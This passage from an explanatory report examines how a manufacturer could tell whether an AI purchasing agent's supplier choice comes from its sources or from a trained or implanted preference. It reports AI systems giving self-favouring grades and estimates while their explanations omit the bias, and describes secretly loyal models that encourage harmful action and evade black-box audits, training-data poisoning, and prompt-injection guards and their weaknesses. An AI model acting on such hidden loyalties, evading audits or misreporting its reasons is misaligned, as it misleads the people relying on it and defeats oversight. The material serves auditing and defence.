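Suppose the manufacturer investigates a second order. One of the pages the agent read is a trade-fair report that mentions Alder and contains an unusual phrase. The manufacturer scores the choice with and without the page, then repeats both measurements on a reference model, which it believes lacks the suspected preference. These invented figures give the log-odds of Alder over Birch, with the probability of Alder in brackets if there are no other options:

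| | With the page | Without the page |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 3.0 (95%) | 0.0 (50%) |
| Reference model | 0.5 (62%) | 0.0 (50%) |

On the suspect model, removing the page takes the score from 3.0 to 0.0, so the context share is 100%. This is correct for the suspect model, since the agent would have favored neither supplier without the page. But the same page adds only 0.5 to the reference model's score. The other 2.5 requires both the page and the suspect model's weights.

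The reference model's context share is also 100%, because the page accounts for all of its 0.5. The two shares are identical even though one model picks Alder 95% of the time and the other 62%.

The manufacturer could instead keep the page and swap the model. The log-odds would fall from 3.0 to 0.5, which suggests that the weights account for 83% of the score. The page's share was 100%, so the two shares add up to 183%, because both calculations count the same 2.5. The earlier formula for the interaction between two sources also applies to a page and a set of weights, and gives 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.0 + 0.0 = 2.5. Shapley values would divide the 3.0 into 1.75 for the page and 1.25 for the weights, but neither removing the page nor swapping the model would lower the log-odds by those amounts.

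Removing the page would fix this order but not the model. Blaming the page's author would be premature, because although Alder may have paid for the phrase to appear, a trigger can be ordinary wording the author used by chance.

The 2.5 doesn't prove tampering either, because models differ in how strongly they react to ordinary text. In one experiment in *Incumbent Advantage*, models chose between a well-known skincare brand and an invented one with an identical product. When the researchers added aggressively worded, made-up clinical evidence to the invented brand's description, Claude Sonnet chose that brand in 8.8% of trials, GPT-4o-mini in 92.5% and Gemini 3 Flash in 100%. Gemini was more responsive than Claude to that kind of claim. No developer could have trained it to favour a brand the researchers had invented, yet a comparison using Claude as the reference model would suggest a strong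 trained preference for that brand.

### Why interacting causes have no fixed shares

Geneticists ran into the same problem when they tried to divide the causes of a trait between genes and environment. They used analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a set of measurements among the factors that differ between them. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, objected to reading the result as a division of causes. *Diversity and its causes*, a later paper on Lewontin's work, explains that the split depends on which genes and environments are present in the population sampled, and how common each is. Genes could account for most of the variation in one population and little in another, even if they worked the same way in both.

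The two-by-two example shows how this happens. Suppose an auditor collects many runs. A fraction p of them include the page, a fraction q use the suspect model, and the two are independent. The variance in the log-odds then has three parts:

variance from the page = p(1 − p) × (0.5 + 2.5q)²

variance from the model = q(1 − q) × (2.5p)²

variance from the interaction = p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) × 2.5²

The auditor would get very different shares depending on the mix of runs:

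| Runs with the page | Runs on the suspect model | Page | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% | 16% | 75% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% | 64% | 4% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Every row uses the same four log-odds scores. The choice of model accounts for most of the variation when the page is nearly always present, but when the page is rare, the models usually behave alike and the choice seems unimportant.

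The last row corresponds to ordinary context attribution, which changes the sources and keeps the weights fixed. Because the weights never vary, they can't account for any variation, so the method attributes all of it to the page. Running the attribution more often, or with a more accurate method, would not change this.

In the example, the page adds 3.0 to one model's score and 0.5 to the other's, so its effect means little unless the manufacturer also names the model. If the causes didn't interact, each would have a single effect. For instance, the page might add 0.5 to either model's score, and the suspect weights might add 2.5 with or without the page. The manufacturer could then report each effect without mentioning the other cause, although each cause's share of the variance would still depend on the mix of runs.

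The manufacturer also has only one order to explain. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, says it is widely accepted that when genes and environment are entangled, giving either one particular credit for a trait in a single case makes no sense. One factor may still cause more of the variation across a population, but Northcott argues elsewhere that analysis of variance is a poor way to measure causal strength.

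Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's agricultural examples blur the difference between the effect of a crop variety or location and the measurable factors behind that effect. This objection does not affect the point about sampling, but it also applies to the manufacturer's page. The 3.0 is the effect of the whole page, and the manufacturer would need finer tests to find out whether the unusual phrase was responsible.

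### When a brand matters

*Incumbent Advantage* has a real example of a small share that hides a large effect. Over 14,395 trials, the researchers varied a product's brand, list position, and product data, such as rating, price and number of reviews, and measured where the models ranked it among ten products. Product data explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, position 6.5%, and brand 1.2%.

The average ranks, where 1 is best, give a different impression:

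| Product data | Well-known brand | Invented brand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Medium quality | 1.50 | 5.62 | 4.12 |
| Low quality | 9.61 | 9.98 | 0.37 |

A well-known name made no difference to the ranking of an excellent product and almost none to that of a poor one, but it moved a middling product up by about four places. Hiding suppliers' names could therefore change the choice between two suppliers with similar, unremarkable offers, which is probably the usual case for valves. The manufacturer would expect very little change if it took the 1.2% as a general measure of how much brands matter.

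Brand's 1.2% share also depends on which products the researchers included and on the mix of brands. Brand would have explained nothing if they had tested only high-quality products, and much more than 1.2% if they had tested only medium-quality ones. The published averages and shares are consistent with about one trial in ten using the well-known brand. With an even split between known and invented brands, the same averages would give brand a share of about 3%.

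The effect of the product data varied, as the effect of the brand did. In another experiment, the researchers gave the invented brand a slightly better rating than the well-known one. Claude Sonnet then chose the invented brand in 22% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash in 83% and GPT-4o-mini in 92%, so the effect of the same change in the text depended on the model's weights.

### Loyalties that appear only under certain conditions

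The two-by-two table has the same structure as the definition of a narrow secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger (2026) used to build test models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. In their definition, a model has an objective that favours a specific actor and becomes active only under a private condition. When the condition is present, the model is more likely than a baseline model to produce outputs that favour the actor; otherwise the two behave alike. In the example, the shift from the baseline is 2.5 with the page and zero without it. Measuring this shift requires a second model, so an attribution run on the suspect model alone can't detect it.

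Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct to favour a particular politician. When there was evidence that a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to take harmful action. The training data consisted of about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, this evidence was present and the assistant encouraged the user. In others, the evidence was missing or the user supported a different politician, and the assistant refused. The researchers also penalized changes in the models' behaviour in ordinary conversations.

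The finished models showed the behaviour in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, in at most 2.5% where the condition was missing, and in at most 1% where the politician was different. The refusals in the training data made the loyalty narrow. A model trained without them showed the behaviour in 22% of conversations where the condition was missing and in 19% where the politician was different.

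The researchers did not run context attribution, but these rates suggest that removing the user's extreme statements would nearly always end the behaviour, so the context share would be close to 100%. That result would be accurate, but it would not mean the model was blameless.

The audits used only the models' text. Five fixed techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its answer, produced 150 responses per model at each level of auditor knowledge. Petri, an automated auditor that holds its own conversations with a model, ran 20 audits per model at each level. The table covers the three main models, and people checked all the percentages:

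| What the auditor knew | Fixed techniques | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| The politician, but not the condition | 3% to 6% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| Both | 5% to 17% | 40% to 50% |

Even auditors who knew the condition found nothing unless they also knew the politician. An auditor could in principle test every combination of condition and beneficiary, but the number of conversations needed grows quickly. With 40 possible conditions, 50 possible beneficiaries and 20 conversations for each pair, the audit would take 40,000.

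High detection rates at the last level are hard to interpret, because untrained models sometimes looked loyal too. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, the smallest untrained model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the trained version of the same model. With only 20 audits each, the difference may be chance, but an auditor who tested both without knowing which was which would probably have judged the wrong one to be loyal. This probably happened because small models sometimes go along with extreme requests, whoever they benefit. The fixed techniques gave no confirmed detections on untrained models, but only after people had reviewed the results. An AI judge had flagged 106 responses in total, and 35 were false alarms.

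Comparing beneficiaries worked better. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fully informed audit of the middle-sized model with four other politicians in place of the actual beneficiary. Under the fixed techniques, 18% of responses showed apparent loyalty to the actual beneficiary, compared with 4% to 8% for the others.

The manufacturer starts with more information than most of these auditors had, because it has a recorded order in which the suspected behaviour occurred and knows that Alder benefited. If attribution traces the order to one unusual phrase, that phrase is a candidate for the condition, which is the most useful thing a large share can provide here. The manufacturer would still need to compare the result with those for other models and suppliers. The experiment also tested loyalty in extreme political advice from fairly small models, so its detection rates may not apply to purchasing.

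### How guards use attribution

If the model is sound and a source strongly influenced the order, one might suspect the source of manipulating the agent. Some security tools use a version of this inference to protect agents from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

CausalArmor, the defence by Kim and colleagues, checks actions with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending money. It uses leave-one-out to measure how much the user's request and each untrusted text, such as a tool result, support the proposed action. CausalArmor flags a text if

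Δ(text) > Δ(user's request) − τ

where Δ is the leave-one-out score per token and τ sets how cautious the guard is. With τ = 0, it flags any text that supports the action more than the user's request does. Another model then removes instructions from the flagged text while trying to keep the facts. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the text, and the agent decides again. Kim and colleagues argue that the request normally provides most of the support for an action, whereas a successful injection replaces it. They report that almost no attacks succeeded in their tests, while the agent remained nearly as useful as it was without a defence.

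*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether external text informed an agent or commanded it. Its guard runs the agent again from the same history, but with the external text rewritten to weaken any instructions and keep the information. The guard allows the original tool call if the agent makes essentially the same call again, and treats it as the product of an injection if the call disappears or changes substantially. No standard attack succeeded in the paper's tests, and the agent lost about 3% of its usefulness. Attackers who knew the defence and could keep adjusting their text succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5.

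He et al. exclude cases where the user lets untrusted text fully determine an action. Their example is a request to complete the to-do list in a file. An attacker who can edit the file can simply add an item, without hiding a command. The manufacturer would create a similar case if it told its agent to buy from whichever supplier a certain review recommends.

### When legitimate influence looks like an attack

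*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether influence scores can distinguish authorized from unauthorized actions. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. In one version, the request includes her account number, and in the other, the agent gets the number from a legitimate banking tool. The user has authorized the same transfer in both versions, and the agent makes the same tool call.

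The researchers built 24 such pairs, six each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. They scored both versions in each pair with a measure based on CausalArmor, which subtracts the support from untrusted text from the support from the user's request, so lower values look more like an attack. Moving the required value from the request to the tool result lowered the score in all 24 pairs, by an average of 1.18 when Llama-3.3-70B calculated the scores and 1.01 when Gemma-3-12B did.

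An accurate influence measure should show this. Without the tool result, the model has no access to the digits of the account number, so the probability of the transfer falls sharply. Nearly all of the shift came from the value that had moved (99.7% with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma). The mistake is to treat the influence as a sign of an attack.

The scores contained some information about real attacks. Ahad and colleagues also scored unauthorized versions of the actions, such as sending the money to Mallory instead of Alice. On average, these scored lower than the authorized actions that used a tool result, by 0.53 for Llama and 0.46 for Gemma. But the harmless change in where the value came from shifted the scores about twice as far. In individual cases, the harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of 24 for Llama but only 14 of 24 for Gemma.

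With thresholds that avoided every false alarm, the guard caught only 12 of 48 unauthorized actions using Llama's scores and 18 of 48 using Gemma's. Scoring the recipient separately from the rest of the call wouldn't help much, because both Alice's account number and Mallory's would come from external text.

AttriGuard also had trouble with these cases. In repeated tests, it blocked 47% of authorized actions and 36% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Calls that exactly matched the second run passed automatically, which let through 138 of 240 unauthorized actions and 70 of 240 authorized ones. The guard's closer review blocked a larger share of the unauthorized actions it examined, but fewer of them reached it.

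However, blocking a call doesn't determine the final outcome, because the agent can try again. On 14 more natural tasks with a conflicting instruction in the external text, AttriGuard reduced unauthorized outcomes from 17 of 70 runs to 2. Imperfect influence scores can therefore still be useful in a guard.

The audit has several limits:

- Ahad and colleagues constructed the 24 pairs to isolate one change, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.
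- They supplied the unauthorized actions for scoring instead of waiting for an agent to choose them.
- They could not find released code for the part of CausalArmor they wanted to test, so they reconstructed its score from the published description. The reconstruction behaved broadly as Kim and colleagues had reported, but it may differ from the original in ways that matter.
- A CausalArmor flag leads to cleaning, not automatic refusal. In a separate check on 26 harmless decisions, the reconstructed guard activated 18 times and added about 2.4 seconds each time. This shows unnecessary work, not failed tasks.

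The first result probably doesn't depend on these details, because any accurate removal score should rise for a text that supplies a value the agent needs.

The same reasoning applies to suppliers. If the manufacturer asks for the fastest delivery and names no supplier, it has authorized the agent to choose one based on delivery information. The tool description and the review should then have a large effect, and an agent doing exactly what its owner wanted could produce the earlier context share of 78%. A share near zero would be more worrying, since it would suggest the agent had ignored the evidence it was supposed to compare.

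Whether Alder manipulated the agent depends on facts that attribution doesn't measure. Alder informed the agent if its claim to deliver faster than its rivals is true, but misled it if not, and the log-odds would be identical either way. AttriGuard would probably let the false claim through, because it reads as information rather than a command. A line telling the agent to ignore other suppliers would exceed anything the manufacturer had authorized, even if it had little effect. To tell these cases apart, the manufacturer has to read the text that attribution found, compare it with the instructions it gave the agent, and check Alder's delivery records.

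## Tests that separate a trained preference from the influence of sources

Delivery records can show whether Alder's claim is true, but not whether the agent responded to the claim or to Alder's name. Context attribution can't settle this either, because it removes texts without changing the names or the model. The manufacturer has to change the names, the stated authority of a claim, the model, or its training, one at a time. Swapping names takes a few model calls, while changing the training can cost as much as building a new model. Asking the agent for its reasons is cheaper than any of these tests, but its answer is hard to interpret without them.

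### Swapping names and positions

For the first test, the manufacturer exchanges the two suppliers' names throughout the context, so that Birch now claims to deliver faster than any rival and the price page belongs to Alder. It scores both versions twice, once with each supplier's tool at the top of the list. In the order with a context share of 4%, the log-odds of Alder over Birch might be as follows (the figures are invented):

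| | Alder's tool first | Birch's tool first |
|---|---|---|
| Texts as written | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Names exchanged | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The four scores average 1.5, which is the lean towards the name Alder regardless of its texts and position. The effect of coming first is 0.7, half the average difference between the columns, and the effect of the texts is 0.1, half the average difference between the rows. If the texts alone had driven the choice, swapping the names would have reversed the sign of the score, and the average would have been zero.

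The 1.5 still includes the 0.9 that depended on the line "prefer established suppliers" in the system prompt. Repeating the swap without that line would leave 0.6.

Song and colleagues used the same four versions with pairs of real search results that met the same requirements. In each pair, one result came from a site the model usually favoured and the other from a site it usually avoided. The researchers swapped the sites and kept the titles and descriptions fixed. In shopping, all 12 models chose a result more often when it carried the favoured site, by 19 to 65 percentage points. The gain was 2.5 to 24 points for hotels and 9 to 21 points for research papers. Several of these models date from 2026, so the effect isn't limited to older models.

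Favouring some sites this strongly can leave the buyer with a worse item. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items from ordinary searches in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, they did so 2% of the time.

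The manufacturer has to swap the names everywhere, because if "alder" remained in a link or a tool's name, the swap would fail without any visible sign. When Song and colleagues hid all signs of where items came from and then restored them in stages, the web address alone produced over 80% of the total effect in nine of eleven models.

A swap also doesn't show whether the agent favours Alder or avoids Birch. Replacing each supplier's name in turn with an invented one would distinguish the two. This test is worth running because avoidance seems to be common. Most of the models that Song and colleagues tested passed over a better item more often because they disfavoured its site than because they favoured its rival's site.

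### What can look like a preference for a name

A lean that follows the site's name suggests a trained preference rather than persuasion by the sources. But the agent may be using the name to guess at information missing from the texts. Song and colleagues noticed agents justifying a choice by saying that a site usually has low prices, when the item's page gave no price. They added the same acceptable price to both products and repeated the test on five models. The favoured site's share of choices fell in all five, from 88% to 59% in Tulu-3-8B but only from 96% to 94% in Qwen3.5-27B. The missing price therefore explained most of the lean in Tulu-3-8B but little of it in Qwen3.5-27B.

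The manufacturer should therefore state the price, stock and delivery time for both suppliers before it swaps the names. If the agent's preference then disappears, it was based on an assumption about Alder that came from training but may be accurate. A preference that remains is harder to justify.

Telling the agent to disregard something is no substitute for controlling it. In the same experiments, an instruction saying that the site had no relation to the price changed the favoured site's share by at most 1.3 points. Instructions fared little better against list position in shopping experiments by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. From the choices, they estimated a value U for each product,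 where

P(product j chosen) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

and U is a sum of separate terms for position, badges, price, rating, reviews and the product itself.

All three of the main models favoured the top row, but they differed on columns: GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. A product that Claude chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would have been about five times as likely to be chosen in the middle of the top row. Two orderings are enough for Alder and Birch, but with eight suppliers the manufacturer would need eight to put each supplier in every position.

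The term for the product itself covers everything that stayed fixed about a product, including its name, picture and description, so it does not measure brand preference. The researchers never attached one product's name to another, and only a name swap can separate the name's effect from that of the other fixed features. Swaps would also expose persuasion of the kind seen in the shop. When another AI model rewrote one product's description, that product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 points, depending on the buying model.

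### Measuring the lean in money

If the manufacturer can only count choices, a strong preference may be impossible to measure because the agent picks Alder every time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solve this by raising the price of the favoured product until the agent chooses it only half the time. If S(g) is the product's share of choices when it costs a fraction g more than an otherwise matching rival, then

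price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

They applied this to sentences that a seller might add to a listing, in 113,472 trials with seven models. On GPT-4o, six kinds of added text each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price premiums they could support ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Texts could also rank differently on the two measures. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of choices but supported a premium of only 1.6%. Describing a product as kept by nine in ten buyers, when its rival was described as returned by one in ten, won 72% of choices and supported a premium of 22.3%.

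Buecheler and colleagues expressed the effects of sentences and list positions as equivalent price changes, and the same procedure would work for a supplier's name. Suppose each 1% added to Alder's price lowers the log-odds that the agent chooses it by 0.2. A lean of 0.6 toward Alder would then offset a price increase of about 3%, so the preference could cost the manufacturer about that much per order.

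The result depends on the agent's sensitivity to price as well as its preference for Alder. A model half as sensitive to price would show a premium of 6% for the same preference. Nova Micro, a small model, still chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price difference was 10%, so its large premiums are weak evidence of persuasion. The manufacturer should first run the price test on two suppliers with invented names.

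A share of one half can also be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B picked the first option in about 97% of trials. If each supplier is listed first equally often, such a model splits its purchases evenly and looks impartial. Reporting the results separately for each list order would reveal the position bias.

### Changing who vouches for a claim

The second test keeps a claim's wording and changes only its stated source. "Alder delivers fastest" might appear once as an entry in the manufacturer's delivery log and once as an unverified advert. If the log-odds of choosing Alder fall when the claim becomes an advert, the agent was using the claim, which is evidence that its sources influenced the choice, rather than a trained preference.

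Liao and colleagues ran this test on 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. They added a statement marked as either trusted or untrusted and compared the resulting actions across five open models. Changing the mark changed the audited tool or argument in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. In the competing cases, changing the mark from trusted to untrusted corrected 4.0% of the choices and made 1.2% incorrect, so most of the changes were improvements.

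The models only partly discounted untrusted text. On average, a trusted competing statement lowered the log-odds of the correct choice by 2.1, and an untrusted one lowered them by 1.1. Suppliers' adverts could therefore influence an agent even if the manufacturer labelled them all as unverified.

If the agent doesn't respond, it may have a fixed preference for Alder, but it may also treat adverts and records alike or have other evidence that already settles the choice. Counting changed actions makes the result even harder to interpret, because a model's log-odds can shift without changing its action. Qwen3-4B changed its action in only 0.8% of competing cases, the fewest of the five models. Yet in a related test that changed only the mark on an existing statement, its log-odds responded more than those of the three other models tested. DeepSeek-V2-Lite changed its action most often, in 15%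 of cases, but its log-odds responded least in the related test. The manufacturer should therefore use log-odds here if it can.

Some influence also appears only when better evidence is missing. In one task, the user had authorised two bags on a flight, but an outdated preference in the context was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly entered two. When the researchers removed the current authorisation, it entered four, and when they removed the outdated preference as well, it returned to two. The same pattern appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons. In each comparison, the researchers removed one piece of valid evidence and then also removed all the unauthorised competing statements together, so the pattern doesn't show which statement was responsible. In Alder's case, an advert might have no visible effect when a reliable delivery log is available, but still decide the order on a day when the log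 fails to load.

These rates come from tasks that Liao and colleagues designed to mix authorised and unauthorised text, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The mark was also just a phrase in the prompt, and an agent might respond differently to a document that really came from an internal database.

The label itself can change the agent's choice, since the word "unverified" beside Alder's name may cast doubt on Alder in general. Putting the same labels on an unimportant claim, such as one about Alder's packaging, would measure that effect. A more decisive test reverses the claim, so that the manufacturer's log shows Alder delivering late. If the agent still orders from Alder when the request stresses speed, it is probably acting on something other than the evidence.

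### Changing the model

The third test keeps the context fixed and changes the weights. The choice of reference model determines what a difference means:

| Reference model | What it has in common with the agent's model | What a difference suggests | What else could cause the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training | Design and earlier training | Later training introduced the lean | Later training changed how the model reads tool descriptions or follows instructions |
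| Base model, before any training as an assistant | Design and pre-training data | The lean arose after pre-training | Base models often handle requests and tool formats badly |
| Another developer's model | The task and the texts, plus much public web data | The lean is particular to one model | The two models differ in almost everything |

An earlier checkpoint gives the cleanest comparison, but usually only the developer has one. Other developers' models are the easiest to obtain, but they control for the fewest other differences. They can still help show whether something in the texts favours Alder, since a text that influences one model will often influence others.

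The manufacturer should run the name swap on each model and compare only the part of its preference that follows the name. Otherwise, models may agree only because they read the same texts. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools. Five of the models, from five developers, tended to favour the same tools. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request, so much of this agreement may have come from the descriptions rather than shared preferences.

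Song and colleagues compared items that met the same requirements and also found wide agreement among models. Only two of the 12 sites that appeared most often were favoured by one model and avoided by another. Developers train on much of the same public text, and tampering with all their models would be hard, so a preference for Alder that every model shares is probably an ordinary prior.

It isn't certain, because someone could publish thousands of pages praising Alder in the hope that every developer would train on them. A preference can also spread between models when developers train one model on another's answers or judgements, which is how Parikh suspects the open models in that study acquired their preferences.

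The reverse inference, from a difference between models to tampering, is even weaker. GPT-5.4-nano avoided Amazon and eBay while other models favoured them, and nobody takes this as evidence of tampering. To judge whether a difference is unusual, the manufacturer can repeat the comparison for other suppliers. Suppose the lean towards Alder is 0.6 on the manufacturer's model and 0.1 on the reference model, a gap of 0.5. Alder's gap is unremarkable if the gaps for 19 other suppliers of similar size range from −0.4 to 0.6, but it deserves a closer look if none of them exceeds 0.2.

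Each model also needs scores with and without the sources, because the model in the earlier two-by-two example differed from its reference only when a particular page was present.

Model updates can produce differences unrelated to any supplier. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's position bias moved from the bottom row to the top. A supplier in the top row would have gained orders for that reason alone. Blankenstein and colleagues got strangely varying results between runs of a DeepSeek model because the service they called always used the latest version, which had changed partway through without their noticing. The manufacturer should record the exact version of every model and run both conditions close together, or it could mistake an unnoticed update for an effect of its test.

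### Changing the training

A model comparison shows that two sets of weights respond differently, but not which part of the training caused the difference. To find that out, someone has to change one part of the training and keep everything else the same.

Blankenstein and colleagues studied the effects of both text and training on the choice between interchangeable tools. They first edited the text and measured the shift in choices by the total variation distance:

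distance = ½ Σ |share of tool i before − share of tool i after|

A distance of 0.4 means that 40% of choices would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling the description of the most popular tool in each group produced an average distance of 0.42, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools produced 0.34. Changes to names had smaller and less consistent effects. Some bias remained even after the researchers scrambled names, descriptions and parameters, so wording did not explain all of it.

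They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens filled with information about one provider's tool for identifying languages. They changed nothing else. The tool's share of choices rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, and to 12.8% by the end.

This is strong evidence that exposure in training can create a preference, though for only one tool and one model. Training raised the log-odds of choosing the tool by about 3.2, but its final share is still below the 20% that each of the five tools would get from a random choice. Anyone who looked only at the finished model would have concluded that it was biased against the tool. An implanted preference can therefore be hard to see if the model started out favouring another tool, but a comparison with an earlier checkpoint could reveal it.

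Song and colleagues tested preference optimization, the late stage of training that shifted brand choices in Parikh's study. They attached invented shop names to real products and trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of answers. When the better product carried a particular shop's name 80% of the time in training, the models later picked that shop in 70% to 75% of choices between equally good products. The figure was 25% to 29% when the better product carried the name only 20% of the time. It stayed near 50% with an even split, which shows that the training by itself didn't create the preference.

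Every training pair in this experiment rewarded the product that better met the request. A developer could create the same preference for a shop by accident, if that shop sold better products. Somebody who wanted to favour the shop could create it deliberately by selecting the pairs, and no single pair would look wrong.

Balanced training can also reduce a preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over an equally good rival 54% to 63% of the time. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time. If the manufacturer runs an open model, it could train it on similarly balanced pairs of Alder and Birch. If the lean then disappeared, that would not show where it came from, because the training would weaken ordinary and implanted preferences alike.

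The test that would identify the cause is to repeat the original training without the suspected data or reward, which only the developer can do. The developer would need to do this more than once, because two runs on the same data can produce models with somewhat different preferences. For a large model, the cost would be too high to justify for an order of valves, but it might be worthwhile if thousands of customers used the model for purchasing.

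The manufacturer can limit the damage without knowing the cause. Blankenstein and colleagues had a second model list the tools that could do the job, then chose one of them at random. The second model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. For valves, software could pick the cheapest supplier from a similar list of suitable suppliers.

### Looking inside the model

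With an open model, the manufacturer might look for internal activity that represents a source's authority or a supplier's reputation, but finding it doesn't show that the model used it to make the choice. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested this difference in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* They gave four small open models false claims worded with more or less authority, such as "The grass is definitely purple" or a mention of an unverified rumour that it is. The models followed the more authoritative version much more often.

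The main experiment, on three of the models, had three steps:

1. Average the model's internal activity over authoritative prompts and over weak ones, using only claims that agree with what the model knows. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, s.
2. Take two prompts that make the same false claim, one authoritative and one weak, and measure the activity h of each along that direction, z = s · h.
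3. Replace the weak prompt's value with the authoritative prompt's value, leaving all other activity unchanged, and see whether the model now accepts the claim. Then do the reverse.

The edited activity in step 3 is h + (z from the other prompt − z) × s. The researchers made this change at eight layers, one at a time. They report that the exchange reproduced 30% to 68% of the effect of authority, depending on the model, while random directions had almost no effect. Their measure adds the effects of the two opposite exchanges, so a direction that explained the whole effect would score 200%. On average, each exchange reproduced half the reported figure, or 15% to 34% of the effect. These results are good evidence that the direction matters, but most of the effect must arise in other ways.

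In a second experiment, the researchers estimated a direction from facts about states and applied it to facts about countries, then did the reverse. The direction distinguished authoritative from weak prompts almost perfectly, but swapping values along it at any single layer changed the models' choices by less than 4 percentage points. An investigator who had only measured how well the direction separated the prompts would have concluded that it controlled the choice.

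If the manufacturer finds activity that predicts orders from Alder, it still has to change that activity and check whether the orders change. It should also estimate the direction of that activity from supplier choices rather than from other kinds of questions. A direction learned from questions about what objects are made of scored 57% on those questions by the researchers' measure, while one learned from questions about colours scored 9% on them. Even a successful intervention would show only how the preference affects orders, not how the model acquired it.

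### Asking the agent

The manufacturer could ask the agent whether it favours Alder, but *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons not to rely on a denial. In one experiment, coding agents graded answers in a file that attributed them to different models, although a single model had written them all. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to answers labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the reverse on one of two datasets. The agents' reports mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected the grades.

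In another experiment, a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned a possible investment. Claude models gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias on this question. Many of the biases were small, and the results don't fairly rank developers because Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models first.

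The agents were not necessarily lying. A model may be unable to tell reliably what influenced its answer, and the experiments can't distinguish that from concealment. Either way, the manufacturer has to test a stated reason before believing it. The study detected these biases by exchanging names and comparing the answers, which takes fewer resources than the manufacturer's other tests.

An admission is more useful than a denial because it suggests something to test. If the agent says it considers Alder more reliable, the manufacturer can add identical reliability records for both suppliers and see whether its lean toward Alder disappears. Asking the agent to be fair may also help, but it doesn't always work. In the grading experiment, an instruction to give fair ratings removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

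### From results to conclusions

No single test settles the matter, but certain combinations of results favour one explanation clearly:

| Pattern of results | Conclusion about Alder's order | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The lean moves to Birch when the names change places, and weakens when the claims come from an unverified source | The texts persuaded the agent | A phrase in the texts may act as a trigger that helps whichever supplier it accompanies |
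| The lean follows the top of the list | The agent favours the first tool | With more than two suppliers, other positions may matter too |
| The lean stays with Alder's name until both offers state the same price and delivery time | The agent filled a gap with an assumption about Alder | The assumption may be true |
| The lean stays with the name, and models from several developers share it | An ordinary prior is the most likely cause | The models may have learned from the same planted pages or from one another |
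| The lean stays with the name on this model only, and similar suppliers show no such gap | This model has a trained preference for Alder | The preference may be an accident of training |
| The lean needs both Alder's name and a particular phrase, and an earlier checkpoint lacks it | Later training created a conditional preference, which justifies an investigation | The model may simply have learned to understand the phrase |
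| Training records show a deliberate, undisclosed effort to favour Alder | Someone implanted the preference | The recorded effort may have failed, and the lean may have another cause |

The manufacturer's two orders belong in different rows. For the first order, the name swap still showed a lean of 0.6 after the line in the system prompt was removed. If that lean falls to 0.2 when both suppliers state the same delivery time, and models from three other developers show leans between 0.1 and 0.3, the manufacturer can attribute the remaining lean to an ordinary prior and keep the model.

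In the second order, the trade-fair report raised Alder's log-odds by 3.0 on the suspect model and by 0.5 on the reference model. Suppose the manufacturer replaces Alder's name in the report with Birch's, and the report then raises Birch's log-odds on the suspect model by only 0.5. The extra 2.5 would then depend on Alder. If it also disappears when the manufacturer replaces the unusual phrase with an ordinary one of similar meaning, the order belongs in the sixth row. Lamerton and Roger gave their secretly loyal models this structure, which is rare enough among known ordinary preferences to justify asking the developer for an explanation.

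### What separates an ordinary prior from an implanted one

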